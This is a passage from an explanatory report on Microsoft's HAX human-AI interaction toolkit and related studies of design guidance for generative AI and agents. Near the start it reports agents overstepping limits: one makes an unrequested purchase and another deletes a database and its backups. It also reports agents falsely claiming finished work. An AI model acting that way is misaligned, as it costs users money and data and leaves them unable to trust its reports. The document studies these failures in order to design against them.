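Wang and colleagues also describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood. It bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. This looks like an understanding failure under the Playbook's types, because the system treated a request for information as an order. That description would be adequate for a voice assistant that gave the wrong answer, but here it leaves out that the journalist had no chance to refuse the purchase.

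Wang and colleagues studied 695 public incidents and found that what people can see, stop or undo depends on how a company sets up the product as well as on the model. The same misunderstanding would have cost the journalist nothing if Operator had needed his approval to pay. An agent can also act too fast for people to realistically intervene. In another case, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds.

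Other agent failures fit the four types poorly. Mittal and colleagues extracted 6,623 failures from Reddit posts. In the most common category, at 15%, the agent kept running without making progress. Such an agent may have understood the request and not yet given a response. In another 10%, the agent gave a false account of its own actions. For example, one agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user found one unchanged. These shares reflect what people chose to post about, not how often agents fail. In the survey, participants considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice, which is a good reason to look for them before release.

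A team could add questions about these failures to its own copy of the Playbook:

| Question about the product | Answer that brings up the scenario | Failure to design for |
|---|---|---|
| Must it ask before acting? | No | It buys something when the user wanted only a price |
| Can users undo everything it does? | No | It deletes files that nobody can restore |
| How do users learn what it did? | From its own report | It reports finishing a task that it did not finish |
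| Can it work unattended? | Yes | It keeps spending money after progress has stopped |

A designer playing the part of the AI may not be able to simulate all of these failures. *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro, 2025) found existing prototyping methods insufficient for an assistant that follows a user's speech and screen in real time. A designer can simulate an unwanted purchase with a fake receipt, but can't easily imitate an hour of an agent's work on hundreds of files. To simulate that work, a team would do better to run an existing agent on test accounts and copies of the files.

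## Who has used the toolkit and what the evidence shows

Microsoft named a few early users when it launched the toolkit in 2021. Priscila Angulo Lopez, a senior data scientist on one of the company's security data teams, went through the Workbook with colleagues from other professions. They discovered that a solution they had in place would not solve the user's problem. Microsoft reports that this discovery saved a lot of time and resources. Angulo Lopez said it was the only session in which all the disciplines discussed the machine learning model together.

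Justin Wagle, a data science manager, piloted the Workbook on Flagged Search, a feature of Microsoft's Family Safety app. The Workbook helped his team work out where the system could go wrong, what to do about it and how to explain the system to consumers. The team went on to use the Workbook for every project.

Julie Stanford, a lecturer in computer science at Stanford University and a principal at a design firm, used the Guidelines themselves in client work and in teaching. Her firm found that users of a client's product expected it to learn from its mistakes, which it was not programmed to do. She explained the problem to the client using G1 and G2, which cover what the system can do and how well. In her design course, students judge existing AI products against the Guidelines, then choose the guidelines most relevant to an AI feature they are designing. She also grades their designs against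 the Guidelines.

These three accounts are anecdotes from Microsoft's launch article, and none involves the Playbook. Microsoft doesn't say how many teams tried the Workbook or how many stopped using it, and both product teams were its own. In the two product accounts, much of the benefit came from getting people in different professions to talk to each other, and they might have found the same blind spot in a meeting without the Workbook.

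Microsoft also teaches the Guidelines in an online training unit, *Use guidelines for human-AI interaction*. The unit summarizes them in four groups but doesn't mention the planning tools, the Workbook and the HAX Playbook. It then covers the "Responsible AI Standard Playbook", which is about the company's ethical framework and is unrelated to the HAX Playbook.

### Why designers and engineers need to talk

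Independent research supports the idea that these conversations often don't happen. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues interviewed 21 designers, AI engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organizations for *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*. Software companies usually divide the work so that designers specify what users see and engineers build it, and neither group needs to know the details of the other's work.

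The interviews showed how this division can fail with AI. One AI team created a set of labels for media content and handed it to a designer to fit into a voice assistant. The labels meant little to users, so the model needed extensive rework. In the other direction, an engineer who received a very detailed design document thought it was "garbage" because it did not reflect how anyone could build the system.

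Successful teams shared rough material that each profession normally keeps to itself. Subramonyam and colleagues call these exchanges "leaky abstractions". Designers showed engineers raw user data and storyboards, and engineers annotated interface sketches with what the model was doing. On one project, a designer wanted a system to recognize ten facial expressions. Three proved too difficult, but testing showed that two others worked well, and the engineers offered those instead.

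The Workbook brings these people together, but it has them write down requirements at the start, whereas the successful teams kept their specifications open and revised them as they tested prototypes. A team can avoid this problem by going back to the Workbook after each prototype, although none of its five steps includes this.

The researchers recruited participants through university alumni, industry contacts and referrals, and relied on what the participants told them. They did not measure whether the teams that shared more made better products.

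### What practitioners want from guidance

In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) studied Google's People + AI Guidebook, which is comparable to HAX and contains design advice, patterns, case studies, a workshop kit and a glossary. They interviewed 31 practitioners, mostly designers and product managers, from 23 teams at 14 organizations. Sixteen of the participants worked at Google.

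Besides using the Guidebook for design, many participants based talks and internal courses on it and cited it to persuade skeptical colleagues. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidance, using the Guidebook as a benchmark. Participants said they would have to adapt any general resource to their own field. For example, one designer said that a voice product should confirm what the user said, while a chatbot should offer several options.

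They also wanted help earlier, when deciding what to build. One data science team was working on predicting when a search had finished loading all its results. User research showed that people cared only about the first three results, so better interface design would not have made the prediction useful.

HAX meets some of these needs:

| What practitioners wanted | What HAX offers |
|---|---|
| A shared vocabulary across professions | The Workbook has them all discuss the same Guidelines |
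| A case for design work when time is short | The Workbook weighs impact against cost, using the team's own estimates |
| Warning of problems before launch | The Playbook lists likely failures of language products |
| Examples from their own field | The Design Library has filters for product category and application type |
| Help finding a problem that AI should solve | No Workbook step covers this, since the team starts with a planned product or feature |
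| Ways to measure the effect on the product | The Workbook tracks progress but does not measure results |

Angulo Lopez's team found that its solution did not address the user's problem, but it learned this through discussion rather than through a step designed to check.

Everyone in the study had already used the Guidebook, so the sample probably overrepresents people who like such resources. It also included no engineers or data scientists. Participants often thought the Guidebook had improved their products, but several found the improvement hard to measure.

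### Asking users about the Guidelines

*Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (2023) provides the most direct evidence on whether users like the results. A factorial survey is an experiment in which people read short descriptions that differ in controlled ways. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues ran one for each of the 18 Guidelines, describing fictional office software such as email and presentation apps.

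Each participant read about two versions of a product, one that followed the Guideline and one that broke it. In the G1 survey, for example, both versions had a feature that coached people on their presentations. The description of one version specified that it would comment on speaking speed, filler words and inappropriate words, while the description of the other stated only that it would "help you improve your presentation style". Half the participants also read that the product worked well "most of the time", and the other half read that it "sometimes" worked well. Participants rated both versions on measures such as trust, control and usefulness, then chose one and explained why.

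The researchers collected 1,300 responses from US workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. They discarded the surveys for G2 and G16, whose descriptions had not made the intended difference clear, and excluded people who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 1,043 participants, 904 (87%) preferred the version that followed the Guideline. Five of the 16 surveys show how the results varied:

| Guideline | Version that followed it | Version that broke it | Preferred the first |
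|---|---|---|---|
| G11 (explanations) | Offered an explanation | Offered none | 64 of 65 (98%) |
| G6 (social biases) | Image searches for CEOs and doctors showed people of different genders and skin tones | The searches showed no women or people of color | 64 of 68 (94%) |
| G3 (timing) | Paused email notifications when the user seemed busy | Showed them as messages arrived | 55 of 68 (81%) |
| G5 (social norms) | "Consider using..." | "You made a mistake. Replace with..." | 51 of 69 (74%) |
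| G4 (relevant information) | Defined acronyms as the user's workplace does | Used a popular dictionary's standard list | 40 of 66 (61%) |

The percentages don't rank the Guidelines by importance, because each survey described a different feature. For instance, a more striking example of bad timing might have raised the figure for G3.

People who preferred the other version often had good reasons. In the G4 survey, 11 people found the workplace definitions too limiting, six worried about trust or errors, and four were concerned about privacy. In the G5 survey, 13 of the 18 who chose the blunt version liked its tone, and some thought it meant the product was more reliable. A team can therefore follow a Guideline and still annoy a sizable minority of its users. Li and colleagues suggest giving users global controls (G17) when a feature depends on collecting data about them in the background.

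The result for G11 is a reason for caution because participants' trust increased when they only read that an explanation was available and never saw one. Microsoft warns of this danger in its advice on G11.

Preferences and ratings did not always agree. In the G1 survey, 86% chose the specific description, but that description had no statistically significant effect on any rating. G6 had much larger effects, with about 30% of the variation in trust ratings explained by whether the product followed it.

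In the failed G2 survey, the researchers changed "designs you will like" to "designs you might like" to show that a product could make mistakes. Of 60 participants, 22 could not tell the versions apart, and another 20 noticed the word but did not connect it with how well the product worked. Adding "might" is therefore not enough to tell users how accurate a system is.

### What the surveys leave open

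The participants read about products for a few minutes, which is different from using them for months. Telling participants how often a product worked well rarely changed the effect of following a Guideline, and Li and colleagues suspect that one sentence can't reproduce the frustration of using a system that keeps failing. The participants also viewed AI more favorably than the American public did, with 82% supporting its development. Two of the four researchers, Vorvoreanu and Amershi, led the toolkit project.

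The averages also hide differences between users. In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed data from 1,016 of the participants according to how they approach technology, including their attitude to risk, their confidence with computers and whether they learn by tinkering. They found 112 patterns that were not apparent in the combined results. A team whose users are mostly cautious about new technology should therefore test its design with such users rather than rely on the 87% figure.

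The surveys tested the Guidelines one at a time and did not test the Workbook, the design patterns or the Playbook. Neither the surveys nor the two interview studies compared products made with the toolkit to products made without it. Li and colleagues explain that even testing the Guidelines on real products is difficult, because redesigning an AI product is expensive and a mock-up can't reproduce how the system learns and makes mistakes. If a team applied all the Guidelines at once, researchers would also struggle to tell which ones had helped.

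### Guidance for generative AI

*A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compared recommendations from Microsoft, Google and Apple before generative AI became popular. Microsoft's set was the shortest and the only one published with an explicit account of how it was developed and evaluated. Google's Guidebook covers more ground, including some early decisions that Microsoft's 18 Guidelines leave out, such as how to define user needs and collect training data.

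Weisz, He and colleagues at IBM argued in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024) that all this guidance had been written mainly for AI that sorts things into categories. Some of Google's advice, for example, is about balancing false positives against false negatives, which means little when a system is writing a poem. They thought the 18 Guidelines would be easier to adapt but saw problems with two of them. It is hard to make clear what a system can do (G1) when even its developers have not anticipated all its abilities. An explanation (G11) may matter less to someone who just wants a good picture.

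The second objection depends on the task. People can judge a chatbot's picture by looking at it, but they need a way to check its answer about a drug's side effects.

IBM's six principles come with strategies for carrying them out. Three principles rework familiar concerns, such as avoiding harm and helping users understand the system, and three cover features specific to generative AI. The clearest addition is "Design for Generative Variability". A generative system can give different results for the same request, and Microsoft's 2019 paper treated this inconsistency mainly as a source of confusion. Weisz and colleagues also see a use for it, since a product that generates several results has a better chance of producing one the user wants. Another strategy has the team decide whether to expose or restrict abilities beyond the intended use. A team building on a general-purpose language model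 can hardly avoid that decision, but none of the 18 Guidelines covers it.

The IBM team revised the principles with feedback from designers, checked them against existing applications and had two product teams use them. This is evidence that designers can apply the principles, much as the 2019 study was for the Guidelines, but it doesn't show that users prefer the results.

### Guidance for agents

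Amershi, Horvitz, Fourney and Weld, who had all worked on the 2019 paper, wrote *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) with other colleagues. It groups the challenges into those where the agent has to inform the user, those where the user has to inform the agent, and four more that apply in both directions. The Guidelines cover parts of both directions, including explanations from the system (G11) and feedback from the user (G15). But an agent that works through many steps has more to report, and its user has more to specify, than when someone asks an assistant to call Bill.

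Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, propose a new list of 14 principles. They argue that the 2019 Guidelines suit bounded tasks such as search and recommendations but do not fully cover agents that share control with people, remember them between sessions or work in emotionally sensitive settings. The new principles keep the four stages of the Guidelines, and several resemble existing guidelines. For instance, setting accurate expectations is similar to G1 and G2, and timing interruptions is similar to G3.

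Other principles have no close equivalent:

- **Negotiate shared control.** The agent's freedom to act should change with the risk and the stage of the task, and users should be able to override it at any point. G17 provides settings, but a setting chosen in advance may not suit every step of a long task.
- **Capture goals and values in memory.** G12 and G13 cover what users have done. An agent also needs to remember what they are trying to achieve.
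- **Prevent unhealthy dependency.** Designers should remove features such as flattery and exaggerated claims that encourage people to rely on an agent too much. A product could follow all 18 Guidelines and still do this kind of harm.
- **Support shared repair.** The user and the agent should both be able to help fix a misunderstanding. G9 makes correction easy but leaves most of the work to the user.

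Zhu and colleagues' principle of putting consistency ahead of accuracy is more debatable. Their reason is that people can adapt to predictable errors but not to random ones. That makes sense for a tutor that always misjudges the same kind of answer, but it is riskier for an agent that makes payments, because users may lose money before they notice the pattern.

The principles come from 106 research papers, which the team found by searching one database for titles containing "human-agent" or both "agent" and "design". The most common specific subjects were negotiation, education and health, and the team does not list coding. This may explain why so many of the principles concern human likeness and social cues, which matter more for a virtual tutor than for an agent that edits files. Three of the researchers revised the principles after trying them on existing agents, and the team then used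 the final list to evaluate nine agent systems. The Guidelines had a broader test in 2019, with 49 practitioners.
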